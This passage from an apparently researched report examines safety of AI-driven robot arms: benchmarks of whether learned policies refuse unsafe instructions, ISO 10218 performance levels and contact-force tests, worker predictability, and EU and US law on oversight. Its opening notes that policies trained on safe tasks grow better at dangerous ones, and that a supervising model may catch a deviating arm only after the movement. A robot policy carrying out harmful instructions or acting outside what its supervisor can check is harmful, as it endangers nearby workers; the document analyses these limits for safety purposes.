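These figures show that the robots lack the ability to refuse, but they are weak evidence of how much harm would follow. The strict criterion counts practically any movement as unsafe, even a harmless one in the wrong direction, so a robot that failed it would not necessarily have injured anyone. Developers train most of these policies only to produce movements, so the policies have no real way of refusing.

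*HazardArena* (2026) addresses part of this problem by pairing scenes that need the same movement. In one scene, a robot might be told to set a cup of water on a shelf, and in the other, to set it on a power strip. If a policy does the first task and declines the second, it has told them apart, but failing at both shows only that it lacks skill. The researchers found that further training on safe tasks made policies more capable without teaching them to decline, so they also became better at the dangerous versions. If this holds for real robots, an employer who has the canteen arm trained to handle trays better may also make it better at carrying out bad instructions.

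*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) evaluates a robot's behavior throughout a task, using 66 basic scenarios in 13 safety categories. A test of only the end result would pass an arm that brushes past a worker's face before setting a tray down neatly. Deliberate attempts to trick a robot into harmful acts are a separate security problem.

Developers can try using a reasoning model, which is good at answering questions, to supervise a model that controls the robot's movements. Google's newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is uncertain, but Parada's announcement gives no scores.

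A supervising model that needs 8 seconds to judge an action can review an instruction before the arm starts, but it can't review a new block of movements every half second. If the worker asks for something harmless and the arm begins to do something else, the supervisor may detect this only after the movement is over.

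## What safety standards specify and test

Safety standards give engineers a way to measure how hard a robot arm would press on a trapped hand before anyone works beside the arm. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose 2025 edition took nearly eight years to write. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025), the revision spells out requirements for safety functions that the 2011 edition had left implicit.

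ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) applies to the manufacturer and covers only the robot, which counts as partly completed machinery. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) applies to the integrator, the firm that combines the arm, gripper, table, trays and program into a working application. A canteen that buys only the arm and has its own technician install it becomes the integrator.

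### From a risk to a performance level

The integrator works in four steps:

1. List the hazards of each task, including misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee, such as leaning over the arm to reach a glass.
2. Choose a measure against each hazard. A measure that depends on the control system becomes a safety function.
3. Build each safety function to its required performance level.
4. Validate the finished application by inspecting, testing and measuring it.

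The 2011 edition demanded performance level d for the safety functions almost across the board, along with a design in which no single fault could disable them. The new edition lists the functions one by one and gives each a default level. IBF Solutions quotes these four:

| Safety function | What it has to achieve | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | End all the machine's hazardous functions | c |
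| Protective stop | End the hazardous functions that the safeguard is meant to control | d |
| Enabling function | Trigger a protective stop | d |
| Reduced speed | Keep the speed at or below 250 mm/s | d |

An integrator who wants a different level has to justify it with a more detailed risk assessment. IBF Solutions calls the annex with these levels informative (guidance only), but ISO lists it as normative (binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard).

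Engineers usually work out the required performance level with the method in ISO 13849-1. They ask how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether people could avoid it. For a serious injury and frequent exposure, the required level is d if people can probably avoid the harm and e if they can't.

Predictability affects the answer to the last of these questions. If the engineer believes that the worker will see the arm coming and move her hand, the stop needs only level d. The engineer judges this from the arm's speed, the warnings and the worker's experience, and does not have to test whether she sees it coming.

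### Why the red button has a lower level

The stop a person triggers can be less reliable than the one a sensor triggers, partly because the emergency stop is a backup. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, sets performance level c as the minimum, and the other safeguards are supposed to work without anyone pressing a button.

People also need the emergency stop much less often. Suppose the canteen's emergency stop has close to three dangerous failures per million hours, the upper limit of level c, and a technician tests it once a year. At a random moment, there is a 1.3 percent chance that it has broken since the last test. If the worker needs it once every five years, it will fail when she needs it about once in 380 years.

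The protective stop acts many times a day, so if it breaks, somebody will soon walk towards an arm that doesn't stop. At the highest failure rate allowed for level c, this would happen about once in 38 years of continuous running, compared with once in 114 years for level d. The button can therefore have the lower level and still have fewer occasions when someone needs it and it doesn't work.

This reasoning depends on the button being tested every year. If nobody tests it for ten years, the chance that it is broken reaches 23 percent, and the worker won't know whether it works until her hand is trapped and she presses it.

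### The two robot classes

The new edition also makes an exception for very weak robots, which it puts in Class I. According to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), which is based on the final drafts, the moving parts of a Class I robot's arm weigh no more than 10 kilograms, and the arm can't move faster than 250 millimetres per second or press with more than 50 newtons. Every other industrial robot is in Class II.

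The class depends on what the arm could do without its safety functions. The canteen arm can move at 1 metre per second, so it stays in Class II even if its software slows it to 0.25 metres per second.

The safety functions of a Class I robot need only level b. At the upper limit of that level, a stop function running continuously would fail dangerously about once in 11 years. This may be acceptable for an arm that can hardly hurt anyone, but the classification does not account for what the arm is holding. Fifty newtons over half a square centimetre produces a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre, which is below the pain limits for every part of the body, but the same force behind the edge of a bread knife could cut a worker badly.

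Ferraro and colleagues, who work at Italy's national institute for insurance against accidents at work, point out the difficulty this creates for integrators. Suppose the arm's stop has level b, the gripper's has level c, and a protective stop needs both to work. If the engineer doesn't know the exact failure rates, they can claim level b at most for the whole stop. The integrator would have to improve the arm's controls or add an independent safety function outside them.

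### From collaborative robots to collaborative applications

The new edition doesn't use the term "collaborative robot", although manufacturers still use it in advertising. ISO holds that only an application can be collaborative, because the danger depends on the whole job. ISO's introduction to Part 2 compares a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. The same arm could carry either, but the bolt is the dangerous load.

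A robot with power and force limiting is not safe "out of the box", because it is only one component of an application, according to a US technical report summarised by StandICT.eu, a European site that catalogues standards.

Most of the former ISO/TS 15066 is now in Part 2. It covers hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. Ferraro and colleagues note that a fourth method, in which the robot stands still while a person is in its space, no longer counts as a collaborative capability. The annex on protective separation distance is normative, while the annexes on contact limits and how to validate them are informative.

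### Measuring how the robot stops

Part 1 has a normative annex on measuring a robot's stopping time and distance. These depend on the arm's speed, load and extension, so manufacturers typically publish figures for one third, two thirds and all of the maximum for each, giving 27 combinations per joint.

Suppose the manufacturer's table gives a stopping time of 0.30 seconds for the canteen arm, and the integrator has set the laser scanner to a protective separation distance of 1.19 metres. In testing, the arm takes 0.36 seconds to stop with a full tray in the gripper. The worker could cover another 9.6 centimetres in the extra time and the arm another 3, so the required distance rises to 1.32 metres. The installation fails until the integrator enlarges the scanner's field or slows the arm.

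Part 1 also describes safety functions that limit the stopping time or distance. With such a function, the controller would slow the arm whenever a heavy tray would otherwise keep it from stopping within the limit.

### Measuring a collision

To test power and force limiting, engineers measure how hard the robot hits or squeezes a device that imitates part of the body. The limits on this contact go back to research by German accident insurers. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* traces them from a German recommendation to ISO/TS 15066.

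DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), from the insurers' umbrella organisation, gives limits for 29 points on the body. Two regions show how much they vary:

| Body region | Force when clamped | Peak pressure when clamped | Free impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 190 to 300 N/cm², depending on the spot | Twice these values |
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | No higher value |

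Robotiq, a manufacturer of grippers, reports that the 2025 edition keeps the figure of 140 newtons for hands and fingers.

The pressure limits come from an experiment in which researchers pressed on 100 volunteers until the pressure began to hurt. The limit for each spot on the body is the third quartile of the results. About three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below that limit, so a robot arm that stays within it can still hurt people. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries to deeper tissue.

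To test the canteen arm, the engineer would fix the measuring device to the table where a worker's hand could get trapped. The device contains a spring with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the value used for the hand, so 140 newtons compresses it by less than 2 millimetres. The sensors take at least 1,000 readings a second because the first peak is very short. The engineer has to switch off any limit on force or speed that isn't a safety function, or assume the worst case, since such a limit could fail without anyone noticing.

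Say the arm lowers a tray and its metal rim comes down on the device. With invented readings and the limits for the back of the hand, the results might be:

| Measurement | Reading | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force at first impact | 230 N | 280 N | Pass |
| Pressure at first impact | 350 N/cm² | 380 N/cm² | Pass |
| Force while clamped | 120 N | 140 N | Pass |
| Pressure while clamped | 260 N/cm² | 190 N/cm² | Fail |

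A single failure is enough to fail the application. DGUV recommends first lowering the arm's force limit and speed. If the pressure is still too high, the integrator has to change the design, for example by covering the rim with a rubber strip. In this case, a strip that halved the pressure to 130 newtons per square centimetre would be enough.

Robotiq's test of its own Hand-E gripper shows that a passing result can cover only some of the conditions that matter for safety. The gripper closed on a measuring device at full speed and force, and the sustained force stayed below 140 newtons. Robotiq says the result applies only to the standard fingers, because other shapes or sharp edges could change it. It reports no pressure readings, although an application has to meet limits on both force and pressure.

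According to DGUV's *Development and evaluation of a metrological concept for collaborative robots*, companies often measure force with only the two stiffest springs because changing springs is awkward, which leads them to misjudge the hazard. DGUV's 2017 guidance had allowed companies to use only the 75-newton spring in some cases, on the grounds that changing springs made little difference to the measured force.

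ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023) later gave more detailed instructions, covering the measurement method and the design and calibration of the measuring devices. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft report, would provide contact limits for machines in general and cover sliding contact, but ISO had sent it back to the committee by February 2026.

### Standards for other robots

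ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict their access. A robot in a shopping-centre cafeteria would come under ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots. The new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, also covers professional and commercial uses. It had reached the approval phase as a final draft by June 2026.

If the canteen arm were on a mobile base, the integrator would also need another standard, because Part 2 excludes the movement of mobile platforms. ISO 3691-4 (second edition, 2023) covers driverless industrial trucks. To check that a truck detects people, testers put two cylinders in its path. One, 200 mm in diameter and 600 mm long, lies across the path like a fallen person. The other, 70 mm in diameter and 400 mm high, stands upright like a leg.

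The cylinders are a good test of the truck's sensors, but a cylinder doesn't step aside because it expects the truck to turn left.

ISO 25785-1 will cover robots that need power to stay balanced. ISO is also developing *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a common standard for industrial and service robots, which was still a working draft in April 2026.

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closest to predictability. It grades transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, the levels build up roughly as follows:

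- **Level 1** provides a manual that explains how the system behaves.
- **Level 2** adds interactive training in which people can rehearse situations.
- **Level 3** lets the user ask why the system has just done something.
- **Level 4** lets the user ask what it would do in a given situation.
- **Level 5** provides continuous explanations that adapt to the user.

At level 4, a new worker at the canteen table could find out in advance, by asking, what the arm does when a plate is in the way. But these levels grade the explanations a system offers, so a robot could reach level 4 with accurate explanations that nobody in the canteen understands.

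### Can people foresee the next move?

None of the numerical tests described so far measures whether a worker knows what the arm will do next. Likewise, ISO 10218-2 has annexes on separation distances, contact limits and the performance of safety functions, but none on what operators expect. It does have clauses on status indicators, warning devices and unexpected start-up.

*Robotics* (2025), the edition published by the Slovak standards office ÚNMS SR, includes an annex that matches the clauses of Part 2 to the requirements of EU machinery law. For ergonomics, the annex refers mainly to clauses on layout, design and hand guiding, and for warning devices, to the clauses on indicators and signals. Headings and cross-references are weak evidence of what the standard requires, since a clause can require more than its title suggests. But DGUV also treats the matter as a general duty. Its guidance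 lists "clear path design" with good lighting and qualified staff as ways to prevent operators' mistakes, but gives no measure of how clear a path has to be.

The table lists what industrial robot standards provide for each part of predictability and directability, and how an engineer could check that part.

| Property | What the standards provide | How engineers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing whether the arm has power | Status indicators and warning devices | Switch the arm on and look |
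| Knowing that it won't start by itself | Interlock, reset and protection from unexpected start-up | Try to start it without a reset |
| Knowing where it can't go and how fast it can't move | Limits on space and speed | Measure the arm's position and speed |
| Knowing which tray it will take next | Instructions, training and general design duties | No numerical test |
| Inferring its goal from its movement | No specific requirement | No numerical test |
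| Stopping it | Emergency, protective and normal stops | Trigger each stop and measure time and distance |
| Guiding it by hand | Enabling function and speed limit | Release the switch and measure |
| Correcting a step or changing the task | General rules for controls and operating modes | Test the controls, but not whether the worker can make herself understood |

Tested limits also help people predict a robot. If the arm can't cross a line on the table, the worker can rely on that without knowing which tray it will move to next. With an interlock, the worker can also predict that a stopped arm will stay still. The tests don't cover which of the allowed movements the arm will make.

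Before ISO/TS 15066 came out, Eder, Harper and Leonards argued in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (2014) that a robot co-worker has to meet people's innate expectations to be safe. People will expect a robot with a head and eyes, for example, to look at a source of danger. If a humanoid robot in a canteen stared at the window while reaching for a tray, it could mislead a worker without exceeding any limit on speed or force.

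Eder and colleagues also objected that the draft specification assumed engineers could assess a finished task and foresee every hazard before the robot entered service. A robot that learns new tasks on the job doesn't fit this assumption. Learned policies have since made the objection more pressing. DGUV already recommends remeasuring contact forces after a program change, and retraining a model can change every movement the arm makes.

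### Ways to test it

Engineers could test part of a robot's predictability as they would test any other machine. For example, a robot arm might light up a tray one second before lifting it. An inspector can measure the delay and count how often the arm lifts a different tray. If the arm makes 2,995 lifts without a mismatch, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that mismatches occur less than once in 1,000 lifts. At 20 seconds a lift, the test takes about 17 hours.

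This would show that the light is accurate, if the test covers the table layouts that occur at work. Eder and colleagues suggest a further safeguard, a monitor similar to the simple safety layer on a learned policy. It could stop the arm from lifting any tray that hadn't been lit for a full second.

Only trials with users can show whether people notice the light and understand it. Researchers could pause the arm at random moments and ask the worker where it will go next and whether she could safely reach for a glass. A confident "yes" is dangerous if the arm was about to sweep across her path.

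To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of people would give that answer, the researchers need 59 people in a row who don't. For fewer than 1 percent, they need 299. Asking one person 299 times wouldn't be enough, because her answers would all reflect the same habits and misunderstandings.

Simulation can cover many more encounters than trials with people can. Thumm and colleagues used it to find collisions far too rare for any such trial to reveal, but they placed the simulated person at random, so the person's expectations had no effect on the results.

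An engineer could add expectations with the model of an observer that Dragan and Srinivasa used for legible motion. Take the earlier example in which the arm reaches for tray B and the worker guesses its goal halfway through the movement. Suppose she guesses each tray as often as the model says it is probable. In 1,000 simulated encounters, she would guess wrong this often:

| | Straight path | Bent path |
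|---|---|---|
| Attentive worker | 390 | 240 |
| Distracted worker | 450 | 360 |
| Distracted in one encounter out of five | 402 | 264 |

By this measure, the bent path avoids about a third of the wrong guesses. The engineer could then have the simulated worker reach towards the tray she thinks is free and count how often the arm would hit her before it stopped. That would connect how well workers predict the arm's movements to injuries, which the laboratory studies couldn't do.

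People differ widely in how they expect a robot to reach for something, and a simulation with one standard observer would hide these differences. The results are therefore useful only if researchers first fit the model to trials with real workers. Even then, the simulation would be better at comparing two designs than at predicting how many people get hurt.

A safety case could bring the different kinds of evidence together. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For the canteen arm, the argument might run like this:

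- **The arm lights the right tray in time.** The 17-hour test supports this.
- **Workers notice the light while they are busy.** This needs a user trial at a real table, with noise and dirty dishes.
- **They understand it and keep their hands away.** This needs the same trial, repeated after several weeks to see whether people have stopped paying attention.
- **If they still get it wrong, the arm doesn't injure them.** The stopping and contact tests support this.

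The usual tests for ISO 10218 provide most of the evidence for the last step of the argument and none for the middle two. Writing the argument down makes the missing evidence hard to overlook, but doesn't improve the evidence. An integrator could still cite a training certificate as evidence for both middle steps, and an independent assessor would have to be willing to reject it.

### Why the standards test the machine

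The way the standards work suggests several reasons why their tests concentrate on the machine, though the introductions to the two parts of ISO 10218 don't give any. First, a manufacturer sells an arm before anyone knows who will work beside it, and a buyer such as a canteen may hire new people every month. A measured stopping distance still applies when the staff change, but the results of a trial with last year's workers may not.

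Tests also need to be repeatable. Two laboratories that measure the same arm under the same conditions should get nearly the same stopping time. A test of how well people predict the arm would be harder to repeat, because groups of volunteers could differ in experience, eyesight or language, and each group would get better at predicting the arm during the test. Roberta Nelson Shea, who leads the ISO working group, told Control Design that the update brings "much-needed clarity and structure" for companies. A pass mark that depended on the choice of volunteers would work against that clarity.

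The third reason is a principle of machine safety. ISO 12100, the general standard for risk assessment, requires designers to remove hazards first, then add safeguards, and rely on warnings and instructions only for the remaining risk. People get tired and look away, so a protective stop should work even for someone who has completely misunderstood the robot. If standards tested understanding, an integrator might be tempted to argue that well-informed workers need fewer safeguards.

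These are good reasons to keep the machine tests, but they don't rule out testing people as well. The contact limits come from research in which volunteers were pressed until it hurt. Researchers did that once, and engineers everywhere now use the results with a spring and a sensor. Standard-makers could take the same approach to workers' ability to predict a robot's movements. Researchers would find out which light or sound people reliably understand before an arm moves, and the standard would require that signal on every arm. Inspectors would only have to check that the signal works, and workers who changed jobs would already know what it meant, as they do with the red stop button.

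## What EU and US law requires

From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require some new robots on the European market to show operators what the robots will do next. It replaces a directive from 2006. US federal law has no equivalent requirement. It places most duties on employers and leaves the technical detail to voluntary standards.

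The EU's safety requirements are in Annex III of the Regulation and bind the manufacturer, including anyone who builds a machine for their own use. A canteen that buys a bare arm and has its own technician build it into a tray-clearing machine must therefore meet the requirements itself. Machines that reached the market under the old directive stay legal, so if the canteen buys a finished machine in December 2026, nobody has to make it explain its actions. EU legislators amended the Regulation in 2024 to add procedures for emergencies and in 2026 to deal with AI, but neither amendment changed the starting date.

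The table lists the duties most directly related to predictability and directability. The Regulation sets no test for any of them, so the last column lists suggested evidence that each has been met.

| Duty in Annex III | Which machines | Property | Evidence a maker could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicate planned actions comprehensibly (1.1.6) | Self-evolving | Predictability | A check that the signal matches the next action, and a trial in which workers predict that action |
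| Respond to people adequately (1.1.6) | Self-evolving | Mostly directability | A trial of how often the robot does what people meant |
| Stay within the defined task and movement space (1.2.1) | Self-evolving | Predictability | Measured limits on position, and a count of actions outside the task |
| Remain correctable at all times (1.2.1) | Self-evolving | Directability | Corrections at random moments, timed until they take effect |
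| Not start unexpectedly (1.2.1) | All | Predictability | Attempts to start the robot without a reset |
| Stop once someone has given the command (1.2.1) | All | Directability | Stopping tests |
| Suit protection against contact and stress to shared work (1.3.7) | All | Mostly predictability | Contact measurements, and workers' ratings over several weeks |
| Give a remote supervisor information and a stop (3.2.4) | Autonomous mobile | Observability and directability | Tests of alerts, remote stops and lost connections |

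### Which robots are self-evolving

Half of these duties apply only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work at varying levels of autonomy. In the preamble, the European Union describes machines that work on defined tasks in structured surroundings but can learn new actions. However, the testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour or logic", and thinks the term covers much more than many technologists would assume.

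"Self-evolving" could be read narrowly, to cover only an arm that keeps learning at work, or broadly, to cover any behaviour that came from training, including that of a learned policy that the developer froze before delivery. The text gives some support to the narrow reading, since it requires makers to assess the hazards of a machine's "intended evolution" after it reaches the market, and a frozen policy doesn't evolve. But the worker at the canteen table would find the frozen arm's behaviour just as hard to foresee. A careful maker would therefore assume the broad reading, because the narrow one would remove the duty to communicate where she needs it.

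An arm with an ordinary fixed program falls outside these duties on either reading, however puzzling its movements are.

For arms that learn, the Regulation bars changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether the machine or an operator makes them. This could cover changes to an arm's routine as well as to its speed and force, so makers may have to treat a new routine as a possible hazard. For example, a worker may have spent a year beside an arm that clears trays from left to right. If the software learns that right to left is faster, the new order could put her hand in the arm's path.

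Retraining can also shift responsibility to whoever does it. Suppose the canteen retrains the arm in a way the manufacturer did not plan, and the arm now moves so fast that it needs an extra protective device and changes to its safety controls. The canteen has made a "substantial modification" and takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified arm.

### Telling operators what comes next

The duty to communicate a robot's planned actions, for example "what it is going to do and why", is weaker than a full requirement of predictability. It is one of the ergonomic principles that makers must take into account to reduce discomfort, fatigue and stress, and it applies only "where relevant".

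It also covers only operators, meaning the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. The canteen worker probably counts because she stops and redirects the arm as part of her job, but the visitor who walks up to the table doesn't. The Regulation has a wider term, "exposed person", for anyone in a danger zone, but the legislators didn't use it here.

A light on the next tray would be enough to show what the robot will do. Explaining why is much harder for a learned policy, because nobody wrote down a reason for the movement, and a language model's explanation may have little to do with what caused it. A policy that plans one second of movement at a time also has no plan for the next tray until the robot is nearly there. To light the tray in time, the designer would have to add a planner that chooses a tray early and sticks to it.

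Under the same list, makers should avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A screen showing the arm's plan would therefore be a poor solution if the worker had to watch it all day. A signal that catches her attention just before each movement would fit both principles better.

An older, simpler rule may protect more people. Before a machine starts, the operator must be able to make sure from the controls that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent the start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a sound or light warning, and exposed persons must have time to leave or prevent the start. For example, if the danger zone extends almost 2 metres around the canteen arm and a worker is standing half a metre from its base, she needs about 1.2 seconds to react and walk out. A tone that sounds one second before the arm moves would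 therefore come slightly too late.

Mobile machines are required to give this warning only when they reverse. This gap is strange, because US records include a death from a driverless forklift that reactivated. The general ban on unexpected starts still applies to driverless forklifts.

### Bounds and corrections

A self-evolving robot may not act beyond "its defined task and movement space". The movement limit is easier to implement than the task limit. For example, an engineer can bar a robot arm from part of a table, build that limit as a safety function and measure whether the arm ever crosses it.

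The task is harder to pin down because the maker defines it. An arm that carries a bread knife past a worker's face is within its task if the definition is "clear the table", but not if it is "move empty metal trays to the rack". A broad definition is easy to comply with and gives the worker almost no idea what the arm will do, so an inspector should read the definition before the test results. With a narrow definition, the maker can count breaches. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one lift in 10,000 falls outside the task, the arm would have to make about 30,000 lifts without a breach, which takes about a week of continuous running at 20 seconds a lift.

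The closest the Regulation comes to a general duty of directability is its rule that people can correct the machine "at all times" to maintain its "inherent safety". The rule doesn't specify who must be able to make the correction. It could be the worker in the middle of a lift or, equally, the maker's engineers, who could send out new software the following week. The phrase "at all times" fits the worker better, but if a stop button is enough to comply, the rule adds little to the other duties on stopping.

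A maker who wanted to show more could correct the arm at random moments and time the response. If the arm ignores corrections for half a second in every 20 seconds, while it lets go of a tray, twenty random attempts would have a 60 percent chance of missing that gap. The maker would need 119 attempts for a 95 percent chance of hitting it at least once.

An emergency stop has to end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and where necessary it must trigger protective movements or allow someone to trigger them. A humanoid that kneels before its power goes off could meet both conditions. The Regulation also requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over, and no humanoid can be guaranteed not to fall. Where the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet fully, Annex III requires the maker to come as close as possible, but without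 an agreed measure of stability it is hard to judge whether the maker has done so.

### Stress in a shared space

Makers must also adapt their protection against dangerous contact and psychological stress from the interaction to how people share the space with the machine. The European Union distinguishes people who work near a machine from people who interact with it. Engineers have numerical limits for contact, but the Regulation gives none for stress.

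It is reasonable to regulate stress, since a robot arm that keeps startling a worker can harm her without touching her. But low stress can be a misleading measure of safety. Many people who watched the robot dog without signals were fairly confident but wrong about its next move, and a questionnaire would probably find such people relaxed. A maker who reports low stress should therefore also report how close people stood to the robot and how often they predicted its moves correctly.

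### Supervising mobile robots from a distance

If the canteen arm were on a mobile base and drove itself between tables, it would also have to work inside an enclosed zone or detect nearby people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment required it. Where relevant, it would need a supervisory function that lets a person elsewhere receive information and give limited orders.

The supervisor's orders are deliberately limited to stopping the robot, starting it, or moving it to a safe position and state. The supervisor can't use this function to steer it around a chair or send it to another table. The robot also has to carry out its safety functions by itself, even while it follows the supervisor's orders. This limit on directability prevents a careless click in an office from overriding the sensor that has detected the worker.

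The supervisory function may allow "those actions" only when the supervisor can see the robot's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. This seems too restrictive. Taken literally, "those actions" include stopping the robot, so a supervisor whose camera had failed could not stop it. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this. Designers can avoid the problem by having the robot stop automatically when the camera feed fails, which fits another rule in the same section, that the robot must not operate unless the supervisory function is active.

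### Who checks before the sale

For most robots sold in the EU, the manufacturer checks conformity itself, without outside review. It assesses the risks, compiles the technical file, declares that the machine conforms and attaches the CE mark.

The procedure is stricter if a self-evolving system uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. The maker must then involve a notified body, an independent organisation that EU countries designate for such assessments. A learned model that detects the worker and stops the canteen arm needs this outside assessment, but a learned policy that only chooses the trays doesn't if a conventional scanner with a simple controller does the stopping. This makes sense for preventing injuries, because the scanner protects the worker whatever the policy does, but it leaves the maker as the only judge, before the sale, of whether workers can understand what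 the arm is about to do.

Authorities can later ask for the technical file and, if they need it to check compliance, the source code or programming logic. The Regulation defines source code as something humans can understand, which suits a program with explicit rules, but an inspector would learn very little from the billions of numbers in a learned policy. An authority can also order a machine off the market if it endangers people, even if it meets every requirement.

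### What the listing of ISO 10218 is worth

EU law normally uses harmonised standards to turn broad duties into practical tests. Legislators set the aim, experts write a standard that shows one way to achieve it, and the European Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A maker who follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that an inspector who thinks the machine falls short has to show why, instead of the maker having to prove that it is safe.

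The Commission listed the 2025 editions of both parts of ISO 10218 on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions. The listing had been in doubt because of a copyright dispute. Standards bodies earn money by selling harmonised standards, but in the 2024 Malamud case the EU's highest court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in free access to the harmonised standards at issue.

But the Commission listed the two standards under the old directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces 135 days later. Until then, a maker who follows the standards can rely on the presumption. It is less clear whether a maker can do so afterwards. The Regulation's transitional rules protect machines already on the market and existing certificates, but don't mention standards. A maker could cite a clause that treats references to the old directive as references to the new law, but this is a weak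 basis for a presumption because the clause doesn't mean that anyone has compared the standards with the new requirements. It is safer to assume that the standards need a new listing.

Even a new listing would cover only the requirements that the standards address. ISO 10218 has no test of whether a worker can foresee the arm's next move, so a maker that followed every clause could still need other evidence that the arm communicates its plans in a way people can understand.

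Where no harmonised standard exists, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers of machines with AI to base their risk assessment on current technical standards. To avoid liability, it says, they should also consider the state of science and technology. ISO 10218 would still be the natural starting point for the canteen arm. The experiments on legible motion and signals are arguably part of the state of science, so a maker whose arm gives no sign of its next movement might have to explain why it ignored those experiments.

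### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, has a more detailed rule on directability. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
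- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last point would suit a humanoid well, since a humanoid that falls on the person who pressed the button has not stopped in a safe state. The rule is weaker on predictability, because someone who can notice that an arm is behaving unexpectedly may not know where it will move next.

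Article 14 of the AI Act will never apply directly to most workplace robots. The Act originally listed machinery among the products whose AI safety components had to meet its high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, moved machinery to a second list, to which almost none of the Act applies directly. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European rules on accidents at work, says that in practice this excludes machinery from the Act's technical obligations.

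The deal moved only machinery, though the European Parliament had wanted to go further. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports Parliament's argument that products such as machinery, toys and medical devices were already heavily regulated, and that a second layer of rules would mean duplication and extra cost.

In exchange, the Commission has to add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those of Article 14. The resulting timetable is:

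| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, with its duties for self-evolving machines |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14 for AI in sensitive uses, such as managing workers |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 14 for AI in products still on the first list, such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | The matching requirements for AI in machinery |

A workplace robot could still come under Article 14 in December 2027 if its software also manages workers, which is a high-risk use whatever machine the software runs on. The canteen arm's software would be doing this if it rated how quickly the worker cleared the glasses or gave her tasks according to her behaviour.

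The matching requirements will be limited too, covering only AI that is high-risk because of its role in a product. That classification depends on whether the law requires a third-party assessment. For machinery, this generally means AI that ensures a safety function. Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for automation, convenience or better performance has no safety function. The learned policy that decides where the canteen arm goes next would therefore probably not be covered, even after 2028, as long as something else stops the arm.

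Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the change leaves machinery without AI-specific duties for two years. It describes a hypothetical case in which a forklift doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognise a colleague. Neither the driver nor a safety representative can find out why, because there is no record.

The objection is partly right. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for all products to August 2028, so machinery would have waited just as long on the first list. The move lengthens the gap only if the Commission misses its deadline, and weakens protection only if the new requirements fall short of the old ones. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation requires a self-evolving machine to allow the recording of data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for a year. But these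 records serve only to show authorities that the machine conforms, so the objection is right that the forklift driver would have no right to see them under this rule.

### The United States

In the US, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 places duties on the employer rather than the manufacturer. Its general duty clause requires a workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. No federal rule requires manufacturers to show, before they sell an industrial robot, that workers will understand it, so their main legal risk is a lawsuit after an injury.

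To enforce the clause, OSHA has to show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it. If the canteen arm broke a worker's forearm, OSHA could easily argue that being struck by a robot is a recognised hazard and that a scanner would have prevented the injury. OSHA would find it much harder to argue that the arm was too difficult to predict, because there is no accepted measure of predictability that the employer could have failed to meet.

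OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. Its technical manual has a chapter on them that helps inspectors and employers recognise hazards but creates no new duties. The main standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, is voluntary, but OSHA can use it as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard and had a way to deal with it. Its 2025 edition adopts ISO 10218 for the United States, so it has the same gap concerning workers' expectations.

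In US law, the lockout rule comes closest to a binding duty of predictability. It requires employers to control a machine's energy during servicing if an "unexpected" start could injure someone. Many of the recorded robot deaths happened during maintenance, which this rule covers.

In 1996, in a case against General Motors, a federal appeals court held that the rule, which covers "unexpected" starts, didn't apply to machines that gave workers enough warning before starting. OSHA proposed deleting the word "unexpected" in 2016 but dropped the proposal in 2019. The court's reading allows an adequate warning to replace a lock, which is risky because a worker with her head inside a machine may not hear the warning or get out in time. EU law and ISO 12100 allow manufacturers to rely on warnings only for risks that remain after other protective measures.

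### Duties that nobody can measure

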